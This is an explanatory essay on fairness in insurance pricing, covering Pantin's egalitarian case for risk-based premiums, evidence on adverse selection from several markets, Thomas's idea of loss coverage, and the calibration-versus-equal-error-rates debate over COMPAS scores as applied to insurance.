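Pantin argues that risk-based prices share out the benefits of insurance more equally. Most people who defend these prices as fair say instead that customers should cover their own costs. Pantin finds that unconvincing, since many businesses charge a flat rate to customers who cost them different amounts and nobody complains of injustice. Pantin doesn't rely on adverse selection either. Risk-averse people will pay somewhat more than their expected loss, so fairly rough risk classes may be enough to keep them in the market.

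In Pantin's example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical costs of 5,000 this year, while David expects 3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected loss for full cover, so Charles would pay at most 6,250 and David 4,375. Pantin measures what each man gains from insurance by his consumer surplus, which is the most he would pay minus the price he actually pays.

| | Charles | David | Gap |
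|---|---|---|---|
| One price | 4,250 | 4,250 | 0 |
| Gain at one price | 2,000 | 125 | 1,875 |
| Risk-based price | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Gain at the risk-based price | 1,250 | 875 | 375 |

Both arrangements raise 8,500 in premiums and create a total gain of 2,125. The single price equalises what the two men pay but gives Charles sixteen times as much of the gain as David, whereas risk-based prices give him less than one and a half times as much. Pantin concludes that both sides are egalitarian but disagree about whether to equalise the cost of insurance or its benefits.

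The general argument takes two lines of algebra. Let D be the most a person will pay and C their expected loss, and suppose both are higher for person 1 than for person 2. At a single price P, which cancels out, person 1's gain exceeds person 2's by

(D₁ − P) − (D₂ − P) = D₁ − D₂

If each pays their own expected loss, the difference is

(D₁ − C₁) − (D₂ − C₂) = (D₁ − D₂) − (C₁ − C₂)

The second figure is always smaller, because C₁ is greater than C₂. For Charles and David it is 1,875 − 1,500, or 375.

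But the algebra shows only that the high-risk person's lead shrinks under risk-based prices, and the low-risk person can end up ahead by even more. Suppose two people each have 10,000 in savings and the same attitude to risk as the drivers in earlier examples. One has a 90% chance of losing 9,000 and the other a 70% chance. They would pay at most 8,741 and 8,005 for full cover. At a single price of 7,200, they gain 1,541 and 805, a gap of 736. At risk-based prices of 8,100 and 6,300, they gain 641 and 1,705, a gap of 1,064 in the other direction. The single price is more equal by Pantin's own measure, because insurance priced at expected loss offers little to a person who is almost certain to need it. Pantin's result therefore needs a further condition and can fail for people who are already seriously ill.

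Prices that gave both men equal gains would not be accurate either. For Charles to gain as much as David, he would have to pay 5,187.50, which is more than his expected loss, while David paid 3,312.50. Competing insurers couldn't sustain those prices, because a rival would offer Charles a better deal. So in this example the principle favours risk-based prices over a single price, but it doesn't imply that the ideally fair price equals expected loss.

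The argument also rests on moral assumptions, most of which Pantin states openly. These include that we can compare different people's well-being, that an extra dollar of gain is worth the same to each person, and that we should judge insurance by how it divides the gains it creates, regardless of how well off its customers already are. Pantin also assumes that the fair division is an equal one, and cites experiments in which Americans asked to split a sum of money tend to split it equally. The argument's factual assumptions are that people differ only in their expected losses and that those who expect to lose more are willing to pay more for insurance.

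A luck egalitarian can refuse to judge insurance separately from everything else. If Charles and David each earn 20,000, the single price leaves both with 15,750. Risk-based prices leave Charles, who has the disease, with 15,000 and David with 16,500. Charles gains more from insurance at a single price mainly because he would be much worse off without it. Someone who thinks society should compensate him for the disease will see his larger gain as part of that compensation.

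Pantin answers that society can help Charles through taxes while insurers continue to charge him 5,000. This is appealing because it spreads the cost across taxpayers in general, not only people who buy the same kind of policy. Pantin also thinks that using private contracts to redistribute money makes them less voluntary, especially when the law has to force low-risk people to buy. Heath, whom Pantin quotes, similarly says that regulating insurance this way is "essentially to argue that there should not be a marketplace".

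For essential goods, this answer works only if the government actually provides the help. Pantin concedes that the case against risk-based prices is strong where insurance regulation is the only politically realistic way to guarantee a basic need, and suggests that this may explain why American law restricts such prices in health insurance. Daniels goes further and holds that justice requires everyone to have access to health insurance, because it exists to protect people's opportunities in life. He adds that if taxpayers fund proper cover for sick people, healthy people pay back in tax most of what they save through lower private premiums.

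Pantin replies to the objection about unchosen traits that banning insurers from using any of them would have unpredictable effects, as the example of the houses and mansions showed. But a narrower ban can work well. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham point out that if insurers must ignore a harmful gene, their prices automatically move money to its carriers roughly in proportion to what the gene costs, whereas a tax scheme would have to identify the carriers and calculate what each is owed. However, people at low risk may stop buying insurance, and the cost may fall mostly on a small community in which the gene is common. Pantin accepts that a ban may be justified when a disadvantage is severe and compensating for it through taxes would be more expensive.

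The objection from dignity is the hardest for Pantin to answer, because it doesn't concern the distribution of money. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Charging Black customers more for life insurance would demean them even if the premium were accurate and the state refunded the difference, whereas charging more to insure a riverside house against flooding demeans nobody. Pantin accepts that such harms can be decisive, doubts that any tax-funded payment could repair them, and admits that applying the egalitarian argument rigorously to race, sex or genes "would feel cruel".

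## What happened when accurate predictors were banned, 1990s to 2026

Dignity may be a good reason to stop insurers from using an accurate predictor, but a ban does people little good if it leaves them with no insurance to buy. Insurers often warn that charging everyone the same price will drive low-risk customers away until the market fails.

The theory of adverse selection shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, counted more than 130 American court opinions discussing adverse selection by August 2007. They found that policymakers had relied mainly on theoretical models, although studies had detected adverse selection in some markets and not in others. They recommended studying a market before deciding how to regulate it.

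### How economists look for adverse selection

Economists usually check whether people who buy more cover turn out to have higher losses. They compare customers who look the same to the insurer, because it can already charge for any difference it sees. Cohen and Siegelman write the test as

Risk = α + β × Coverage + γ × X + error

Risk is a customer's actual losses, Coverage is how much insurance the customer chose, and X is everything the insurer knows about the customer. If β is above zero, customers who chose more coverage lost more than the insurer would have predicted from X.

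Suppose 1,000 drivers look identical to their insurer, and 600 buy full cover while 400 buy the legal minimum. If 60 of the 600 and 40 of the 400 have accidents, both groups have an accident rate of 10%, and there is no sign of adverse selection. If 78 and 22 have accidents instead, the rates are 13% and 5.5%, and the drivers' choices have revealed a difference in risk that the insurer didn't know about.

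The test can mislead when researchers have less information than the insurer or when they count claims instead of accidents. Customers with a high deductible (the part of each loss they pay themselves) don't report small accidents, so they seem safer than they are.

Even a real link between cover and losses doesn't prove adverse selection, because insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A driver with full cover may have bought it because she knew she drove badly, or she may have become careless after buying it, and one year's records look the same either way. The difference matters for a ban because knowing more about customers before they buy would help an insurer with adverse selection, but would do much less about carelessness that begins afterwards.

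Researchers can separate moral hazard from adverse selection by assigning people to policies at random, as the RAND Corporation did in an American study of medical spending. Otherwise they need a statistical model. In *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in Private Health Insurance*, McCanne quotes one such estimate for a group of health plans. It attributed 53% of the difference in spending between the most and least generous plans to moral hazard and 47% to adverse selection.

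### French drivers and British annuities

*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanie, 2000) proposed a general test and applied it to French car insurance. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori, 1999) explains the design. Chiappori and Salanie studied inexperienced drivers because an older driver's accident record gives the insurer a lot of information and is difficult to model. They sorted the drivers into many small groups with the same recorded characteristics. Within these groups, they found no sign that drivers with more cover had more accidents.

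They also looked for moral hazard. In France, young drivers whose parents had good accident records could get a discount, which also reduced how much their premiums would rise after an accident. The smaller penalty could have made them careless, but they crashed slightly less often than other beginners, perhaps because safe drivers tend to have children who drive safely.

An earlier study of drivers in the US state of Georgia had found that riskier people chose lower deductibles. Georges Dionne and two colleagues ran this kind of analysis but added each driver's accident risk, as predicted from facts already on file. With that variable included, a driver's actual accidents no longer helped to explain the choice of deductible. The apparent evidence of drivers' private knowledge could therefore have come from a badly specified model. The French result is not settled either, because Chiappori,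 Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later found a positive link between cover and risk in a French dataset.

The study suggests that beginning drivers knew little about their own risk that the French insurers had missed. But those insurers were free to use the facts they had recorded, so the study can't show what would happen if a law barred them from using some of those facts. A driver who knows he is 19 has no advantage over an insurer that charges by age, but he gains one if the law forbids charging by age. Chiappori makes this point, calling rules against using particular variables a typical cause of adverse selection.

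British annuities come closer to a test of ignoring good predictors, because insurers chose to ignore several. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) uses the records of 42,054 annuities that a large British company sold between 1981 and 1998. The company set its prices by age and sex alone. No regulation prevented it from pricing by address or asking about health, income or occupation, but it did neither.

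The customers who live longest cost an annuity provider the most. They gain most from payments that rise over time, and least from a guarantee that continues the payments for some years if the buyer dies early. The law required most of the buyers in the records to turn much of their retirement savings into an annuity. Of those who had bought at least five years before the records ended, 11% died within five years. Buyers who chose payments rising by a fixed percentage each year were about 7 percentage points less likely to die in that time than similar buyers who chose level payments. In the smaller voluntary market, buyers who chose a guarantee were nearly 5 percentage points more likely to die within five years than those whose policies paid nothing after death.

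The size of the annuity was much more weakly related to mortality. In the compulsory market, an extra £1,929 a year in initial payments (one standard deviation) was associated with a death rate only 5% lower. Researchers who examined only how much insurance people bought would have found almost no adverse selection, even though there was a lot in the type of policy people chose. Moral hazard is an unlikely explanation, because few people can do much to extend their lives in response to owning an annuity.

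Adverse selection made these annuities more expensive but did not destroy the market. In Britain and the United States, a typical person could expect to get back 80–85% of the price of a voluntary annuity. Roughly half of the shortfall came from adverse selection, and much of the rest came from insurers' costs. Finkelstein and Poterba doubt that selection fully explains why so few people buy annuities voluntarily. They cite research showing that someone with no other annuity income may benefit from buying one even if it pays back no more than 75% of its price.

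Competition eventually led insurers to use some of the missing predictors. Prudential, the largest British annuity company, began varying some prices by health about two years after the records end, and when Legal & General began pricing by postcode in 2007, its rivals quickly followed. Customers and insurers had always known the customers' addresses, but now a company that ignored postcodes risked attracting the long-lived customers whom its rivals charged more. A ban that covers every company removes that particular risk, because no rival can use the banned predictor to set prices.

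Detecting adverse selection is also not enough to measure the harm it does. *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information*, another study of British annuities, shows that the harm can't be inferred from the link between cover and risk, because people also choose policies for reasons other than risk. A person may want a guarantee because she cares about her heirs, however long she expects to live.

### The end of Harvard's most generous health plan

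The best-documented collapse happened at Harvard University. According to *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998), the university let its roughly 10,000 full-time employees choose between several health maintenance organisations, which limited the choice of doctors, and a more generous plan run by Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Each plan had to accept any employee at the same price.

Until 1995 Harvard paid most of the extra cost of the generous plan. It then began contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. A single employee on a middle salary had paid $278 a year more for the generous plan than for an average alternative. The difference rose to $731 in 1995 and to about $1,400 in 1996.

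*Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) reports that the share of employees in the generous plan then fell from 20% in 1994 to 15% in 1995 and 9% in 1996. Those who left in 1995 were 46 on average, compared with 51 for those who stayed. The plan lost money because the remaining members were sicker than its price allowed for, so its price rose and more of its healthier members left. The plan closed in 1997.

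A small example from their paper shows why such a closure can leave people worse off. Low-risk employees cost $40 to insure in a moderate plan and $60 in a generous one, and they value the extra cover at $15. High-risk employees cost $70 and $100, and they value it at $40. High-risk employees should have the generous plan, because the extra cover costs $30 to provide and is worth $40 to them. But if everyone joins the plan that suits them, premiums are $40 for the moderate plan and $100 for the generous one. High-risk employees won't pay $60 more for extra cover they value at $40, so they join the moderate plan too, and nobody buys the generous one.

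Harvard's experience strongly supports the insurers' warning that ignoring known differences in risk can destroy a product people want. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss from adverse selection at 2–4% of earlier spending on insurance. Harvard still saved money overall because stronger competition cut its premiums by 5–8%, but those savings came from insurers' profits and were not a gain to society as a whole.

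Still, Harvard did not ban anything in 1995. Its plans had always charged healthy and sick employees the same price, and enrolment in the generous plan had been stable while the university subsidised it. The agency that buys health insurance for state and local employees in Massachusetts kept a similar subsidy. Its most generous plan cost about $2,500 a year more than competing plans, but employees paid only about $600 of the difference, and the plan's share of members fell only from about 30% in the early 1990s to 27% in 1997. That plan was also losing its healthier members, as 43% of those who switched to a health maintenance organisation came from the quarter of members with the lowest medical spending.

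Harvard employees who left the plan rarely gave up insurance. Cutler and Reber estimate that a 1% rise in a plan's total premium cut its enrolment by about 2%, but in a normal year only 1–2% of employees gave up Harvard's insurance altogether. Employees could easily switch to a similar plan, but someone who rejects every insurer subject to a ban has to go without cover.

Cutler and Reber's preferred remedy is what economists call risk adjustment. An employer or government predicts each person's medical costs and pays more to plans whose members are likely to cost more. In the small example, high-risk employees would cost $30 more than low-risk ones even in the moderate plan. If the employer pays that $30 for each high-risk employee, the price difference between the plans falls from $60 to $30, and those employees keep the generous plan. Risk adjustment thus helps to keep one price workable,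 using the same predictions that an insurer could use to charge sick people more.

Risk-adjusting contributions may not always reduce adverse selection much. Pauly, Mitchell and Zeng (2004) studied another large employer that moved from fixed contributions to risk-adjusted ones, and found no discernible effect.

### Community rating when people can leave

New York tried community rating on a much larger scale. From April 1993, the state required insurers to accept every individual and small employer who applied for health insurance and to charge everyone in a region the same premium, regardless of age, sex or health.

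The economists Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared small employers' insurance in New York with that in Pennsylvania, which had no such law, and Connecticut, which had a weaker one. They found no evidence that New York's law had reduced the share of people with insurance, though it seemed to move people from traditional policies into health maintenance organisations.

People buying insurance for themselves fared much worse. By 2013 fewer than 20,000 New Yorkers bought standard individual policies, while more than two million were uninsured. The Affordable Care Act then introduced subsidies and a penalty for going without insurance. State regulators expected this to bring in healthier customers, so they approved individual premiums for 2014 that were at least 50% lower on average than before.

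Employers usually pay much of their workers' premiums, so even healthy workers get a good deal when everyone is charged the same price. A healthy person who buys an individual policy pays the whole premium. That probably explains much of the difference between New York's employer and individual markets, although high medical costs and competition from other kinds of coverage also affected who bought individual policies.

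Massachusetts restricted prices for individual policies in 1996, and from 2007 it required most adults to have insurance and subsidised people on low incomes. Martin Hackmann, Jonathan Kolstad and Amanda Kowalski found that premiums and average costs in the individual market fell after the 2007 reform. Average costs would fall if healthier people joined, so the earlier market had probably suffered from adverse selection. The researchers valued the improvement at about 4% a year per person.

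Australia's private health insurers could not charge older customers more either. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information* (Hoy and Durnin, 2012) reports that younger and healthier people chose public insurance instead. By the late 1990s, only about 30% of Australians had private hospital cover. Hoy and Durnin write that private cover was no longer viable, which is an overstatement because the private market survived. The government introduced a subsidy in 1999, and from 2000 it let insurers charge people 2% more for each year they waited to join after the age of 30. The share of Australians with private hospital cover then rose to about 45%. Insurers can now charge people of the same age different prices if they joined at different times, but they still cannot charge sicker people more.

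These cases support a narrower warning than insurers usually give. Community rating can badly damage a market when risks differ widely and healthy people must pay the full price themselves but can easily leave. Governments have kept such markets going with subsidies, penalties or compulsion, which are other ways of deciding who pays. The United States reduced the federal penalty for going without insurance to zero starting in 2019, and its individual market survived with the help of subsidies.

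### The European ban on sex-based premiums

A 2004 European directive required insurers to treat men and women equally but let countries make exceptions where accurate and relevant statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in assessing risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exception, which let insurers charge men and women differently if accurate data supported it, would become invalid on 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment for men and women. It did not find that the statistics were wrong.

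The ruling required insurers across the European Union to offer men and women the same prices on new policies. Young women lost their discount on car insurance, women lost cheaper life insurance, and men lost their larger annuities. Insurers kept selling all three products, so the ruling did not have the effect that community rating had on New York's individual policies.

The theory would predict this for car insurance, since the law requires drivers to have liability cover and a woman can't avoid the higher price by going without it. Life insurers could still ask about age, health and smoking, which left fewer differences for customers to exploit. These markets survived, but some people may still have bought less insurance because of the ruling. To find out, researchers would have to compare men's and women's purchases before and after it, and allow for other changes in price.

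### Genetic tests

Genetic tests give customers the kind of private knowledge that worries insurers. A person who learns she carries a dangerous gene can buy life insurance before she has symptoms, and an insurer that can't ask about the test charges her the ordinary price.

In 2012, before Canada had any ban, Hoy and Durnin told the country's privacy commissioner that they expected a ban to cause insurers no significant trouble in the near future. For a market to work well when insurers ignore some differences in risk, they said, all insurers must use similar categories, so that none can take another's best customers, and customers must not know much about their own risk that insurers don't. Few people then had test results that mattered enough to affect a whole market, and life insurers in many European countries already worked without such results, apparently with no serious harm.

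Several countries have since adopted or tightened restrictions:

| Country | Rule |
|---|---|
| Canada | A 2017 law makes it a crime to require a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2020. |
| Britain | Under a 2018 code between the government and insurers, companies may ask for only one predictive result, for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. |
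| Australia | Life insurers agreed in 2019 not to use test results for life cover up to A$500,000. In September 2024 the government announced that it would ban their use by law. |

The limits on cover in the British code and the Australian agreement target the customer insurers fear most, someone who gets a bad test result and buys an enormous policy. Thomas (2018) argues in *Why Insurers Are Wrong about Adverse Selection* that insurers exaggerate this danger. Suppose an insurer bases a customer's premium on a 5% risk of death over 25 years, but she knows from a test that her risk is 20%. The policy is a bargain for her, but there is still an 80% chance that she will pay for 25 years and her family will receive nothing. That makes a huge policy a poor gamble for one person, though she may well want ordinary cover.

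But it could be a good gamble for an investor. Someone who owned a thousand such policies could expect about 200 payouts and would have paid only enough to cover 50. Hoy and Durnin warn that companies that buy life policies from people in poor health could make the effects of a ban worse.

They also expected to revise their forecast as genetic tests became cheaper and more informative. When they wrote, the cost of sequencing a person's whole genome was about to fall to $1,000, and it is now much lower. The lack of serious trouble when few people had useful results is weak evidence about what would happen when most people might have them. It better supports the narrower point that insurers don't need to know everything a customer knows.

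### Loss coverage

Thomas, an actuary, argues that some adverse selection can be good for society. He judges this by loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance compensates. Most economists treat adverse selection as harmful whenever it occurs, because prices rise and fewer people buy insurance.

He imagines ten people, each of whom may lose the same amount. Eight have a 1% risk and two have a 4% risk, so the two groups have the same total expected loss. When each person's price matches their own risk, half of each group buys insurance. Under a ban, everyone pays the same price, which must cover the average risk of those who buy.

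| Rule and response | 1% risks insured | 4% risks insured | Price per 100 of cover | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based prices | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 or 4 | 50% |
| One price, moderate response | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 56% |
| One price, severe response | 0 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 4 | 25% |

With a moderate response, the number of people insured falls from five to three, but loss coverage rises. The calculation is

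(1 × 1% + 2 × 4%) ÷ (8 × 1% + 2 × 4%) = 9 ÷ 16 = 56%

Each high-risk person accounts for as much expected loss as four low-risk people. The ban brought in one high-risk person and drove out three low-risk ones, so insurance covered more losses than before. If the ban had instead driven out four low-risk people and brought in nobody, leaving one high-risk buyer, loss coverage would have dropped by half.

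Which of these happens depends on how strongly people respond to prices. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose 800 people have a 1% risk and 200 have a 4% risk, and both groups are equally responsive to price. At risk-based prices, 400 of the low-risk people and 100 of the high-risk people buy insurance. The next table gives the single price that exactly covers claims at three elasticities.

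| Elasticity | Fall in sales if the price doubles | Single price per 100 of cover | 1% risks insured | 4% risks insured | Total insured | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.00 | 283 | 141 | 424 | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 160 | 160 | 320 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 3.40 | 35 | 138 | 173 | 37% |

In this example, a ban raises loss coverage if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. The estimates Thomas collected are all below 1. They range from 0.4 to 0.92 for American life insurance, 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian health insurance, and 0 to 0.2 for American health insurance. The Harvard figure of about 2 is much higher because it measures how readily people changed plans, not how readily they gave up insurance.

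These estimates make a gain in loss coverage plausible but don't establish one for any particular ban. They cover whole markets, but the result depends on how low-risk and high-risk people each respond to price. A gain is more likely if low-risk customers respond less, because more of them then stay when their price rises. In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, Thomas (2007) knew of no data that measured the two groups' responses separately. A ban can also change prices far more than the small differences economists usually use to estimate elasticity, and a person who keeps a policy when its price rises 10% may drop it when the price doubles.

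Thomas describes his 2018 argument as "a matter of arithmetic, not of ethics". The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that a government should maximise loss coverage. In the last table, 500 people buy insurance at risk-based prices, more than at a single price under any of the three elasticities. When the elasticity is 0.5, a regulator who wants to insure as many people as possible should allow classification, while one who wants insurance to pay for as many losses as possible should ban it, even though they agree on every person's risk and response to prices.

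Thomas believes that the main social purpose of insurance is to compensate losses, and that high-risk people arguably need it more. But people also buy insurance for peace of mind. He thinks someone with four times the risk has four times the worry, but concedes that the reassurance may be worth about the same to everyone, in which case loss coverage gives high-risk customers too much weight. Loss coverage also ignores how the cost is shared. In the ten-person example, the one low-risk buyer pays three times his own expected loss.

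In the 2007 paper, Thomas calls his approach a utilitarian starting point. He suggests that a government might give extra weight to high-risk people if they are socially disadvantaged, or might care whether insurance is available to them even if they don't buy it. He also sees little reason to maximise loss coverage for pets, and thinks a government may want less insurance against fines. Making everyone buy insurance would raise loss coverage to 100%, but Thomas rejects this for life insurance because he doesn't think the extra cover would justify the loss of freedom.

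## Calibration against equal outcomes between groups, 2016 to 2026

Thomas could rank pricing rules by arithmetic only after he had decided what an insurance market should maximise. Computer scientists faced a similar problem in 2016, in a dispute over scores that predict crime. Both sides used the same records but applied different tests to the scores, and each found support for its own view. Within a year, researchers proved that hardly any score could pass both tests. Their results also apply to insurance, because a risk-based premium is also a prediction.

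### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe, rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered its questionnaire when they entered jail, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to Dolman and Semenovich's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the model uses dozens of facts about a defendant, but not race.

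The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants reoffended within two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending, though arrests also depend on whom the police watch, and treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk. The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
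|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Had a flag | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Flags that proved correct | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's complaint was about the error rates in the last two rows. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, was almost twice as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, was about 70% higher for white defendants. Both differences favored white defendants, because a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative helps them.

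Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races, which is the idea behind calibration within groups. About six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whether they were Black or white. COMPAS scores are ranks rather than probabilities, so they are calibrated in this sense if each score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the score's value to its customers, mainly judges, and that the score looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly flagged. Dolman and Semenovich, who approach the case as actuaries, think the two sides disagreed about what the score should aim for, with no real dispute about the facts.

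*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the share of flags that proved correct, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Other critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for a flag too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found large differences in error rates at the higher cut-off they preferred.

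COMPAS also did badly on Northpointe's kind of test when ProPublica compared men with women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why no score could pass both tests

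Chouldechova showed that unequal error rates follow from equally reliable flags whenever two groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them reoffend. Her formula comes from counting people. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. Let FNR be the false negative rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that prove correct. The score correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

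Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first term can differ between them. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the score misses 40% of reoffenders.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
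| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A non-reoffender in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, though the score is equally reliable for both groups. A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 3.75% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but only by missing 85% of its reoffenders.

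The formula accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. Even if the flags had been as reliable for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. Such a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The score must be calibrated within each group, non-reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must reoffenders. The last two conditions reflect a general idea called separation, or equalised odds, which requires that predictions do not depend on the group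 among people with the same outcome.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders, with each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For a group with a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y, and for a group with a base rate of 20%, x must equal (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score gives every non-reoffender 0% and every reoffender 100%.

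Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same limits apply to probabilities that a judge or an underwriter estimates without a computer.

Almost every score fails one of these tests, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the designers did anything wrong. How much a failure matters depends partly on how people use the score. Chouldechova, who describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", analyses a simple policy under which a flag lengthens a sentence. If a flag added 12 months, then at ProPublica's error rates Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who don't. But some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help. In those programmes a flag is a benefit, and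 the people with a complaint are those who need help but aren't flagged.

### The same conflict in insurance prices

Fröhlich and Williamson connect these measures to the older dispute about insurance. Actuarial fairness corresponds to calibration, because each class of customers pays what it costs the insurer on average. Solidarity corresponds to independence, also called demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If a car insurer's prices are independent of sex, men and women face the same distribution of premiums even if men cost more to insure.

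The measures conflict in the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, where three-quarters of the men but only a quarter of the women drove long distances. An insurer that ignores sex and sets premiums by distance charges long-distance drivers 600 and the others 200.

| Under prices based on distance | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of drivers who pay 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Average cost of drivers who pay 200 | 200 | 200 |
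| Average premium, all drivers | 500 | 300 |
| Average premium, drivers who claim | 560 | 400 |
| Average premium, drivers who don't claim | 493 | 294 |

The prices are calibrated for men and for women, but they satisfy neither independence nor separation. A single price of 400 satisfies both because everyone pays the same, but it is not calibrated for either sex, since men cost 500 on average and women 300.

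Fröhlich and Williamson write that the impossibility results look less surprising given the long conflict between actuarial fairness and solidarity. That is broadly right, although the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns the conflict between calibration and separation, not independence. Calibration conflicts with independence for a simpler reason. If men cost insurers more on average, prices that match costs within each sex must be higher on average for men.

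An insurer can also satisfy independence without charging everyone the same price. If half the men and half the women commute, an insurer can charge commuters 500 and other drivers 300, and the same share of each sex will pay each price. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that the more traits prices must be independent of, the closer they come to a single price.

They see the choice between the two measures as a choice about responsibility. Under calibration, people pay for their own predicted risk, while under independence they don't pay for the part associated with their group. They suggest a compromise in which society decides which facts people should be responsible for, and prices must be independent of protected traits among people who are alike in those facts. Insurers could charge by distance if drivers should be responsible for how far they drive, since a man and a woman who drive equally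 far would pay the same. Insurers couldn't do so if many people drive far only because they can't afford to live near their jobs and society decides not to hold them responsible for that.

Applied to the table, ProPublica's kind of complaint would be that men who make no claim pay 68% more than women who make no claim. This sounds odd in insurance because a claim-free year is weak evidence that a driver was overcharged. Most people who drive long distances also make no claim in a given year. Dolman and Semenovich therefore distinguish a person's outcome from the underlying trait that should matter morally, which in insurance is expected cost. They propose that people with the same true expected cost should pay the same on average in every group.

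They argue that separation makes more sense when people fully control the outcome. On that reasoning, a defendant who chooses not to reoffend has a stronger complaint about being flagged as high-risk than a lucky driver has about a high premium. But nobody can observe a driver's true expected cost, so an insurer using their measure would have to test its prices against its own best estimate of that cost.

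### What calibration leaves open

Calibration doesn't determine which prices to charge, even when prices must be calibrated separately for men and women. Prices based on sex alone and prices based on distance both pass that test, but short-distance men pay 500 when prices are based on sex and 200 when they are based on distance. Fröhlich and Williamson prove more generally that however an insurer sorts people into classes, charging each class its average cost makes the prices calibrated for those classes.

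An insurer that wanted to deter men who drive short distances could exploit this by not asking about distance, and an auditor who checked calibration by sex would find nothing wrong. In 2018, the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made a similar point about lending. A bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people in poor areas.

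Defenders of accuracy can answer that they also want predictions to separate high risks from low ones, and distance driven does this better than sex. But if the insurer never recorded a fact, an auditor can't measure how much it would have improved the predictions.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, closes part of the gap by checking calibration in many overlapping groups, such as men, city drivers and men who drive in cities. The method starts with any set of predictions and searches for a group in which people with the same prediction have an average outcome that differs from it. It corrects the prediction for those people and searches again.

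Suppose the insurer starts with prices based on sex, and an auditor adds short-distance drivers to the list of groups. The 125 short-distance men pay 500 but cost 200, so the method cuts their price to 200. After correcting the other mismatches, it arrives at the distance prices. Each correction reduces the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops.

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) regard multicalibration as the closest an insurer could get to an actuarially fair premium for each individual. But someone still has to choose the groups. Adding more groups can't satisfy anyone who wants independence, because finer calibration makes prices follow differences in cost more closely.

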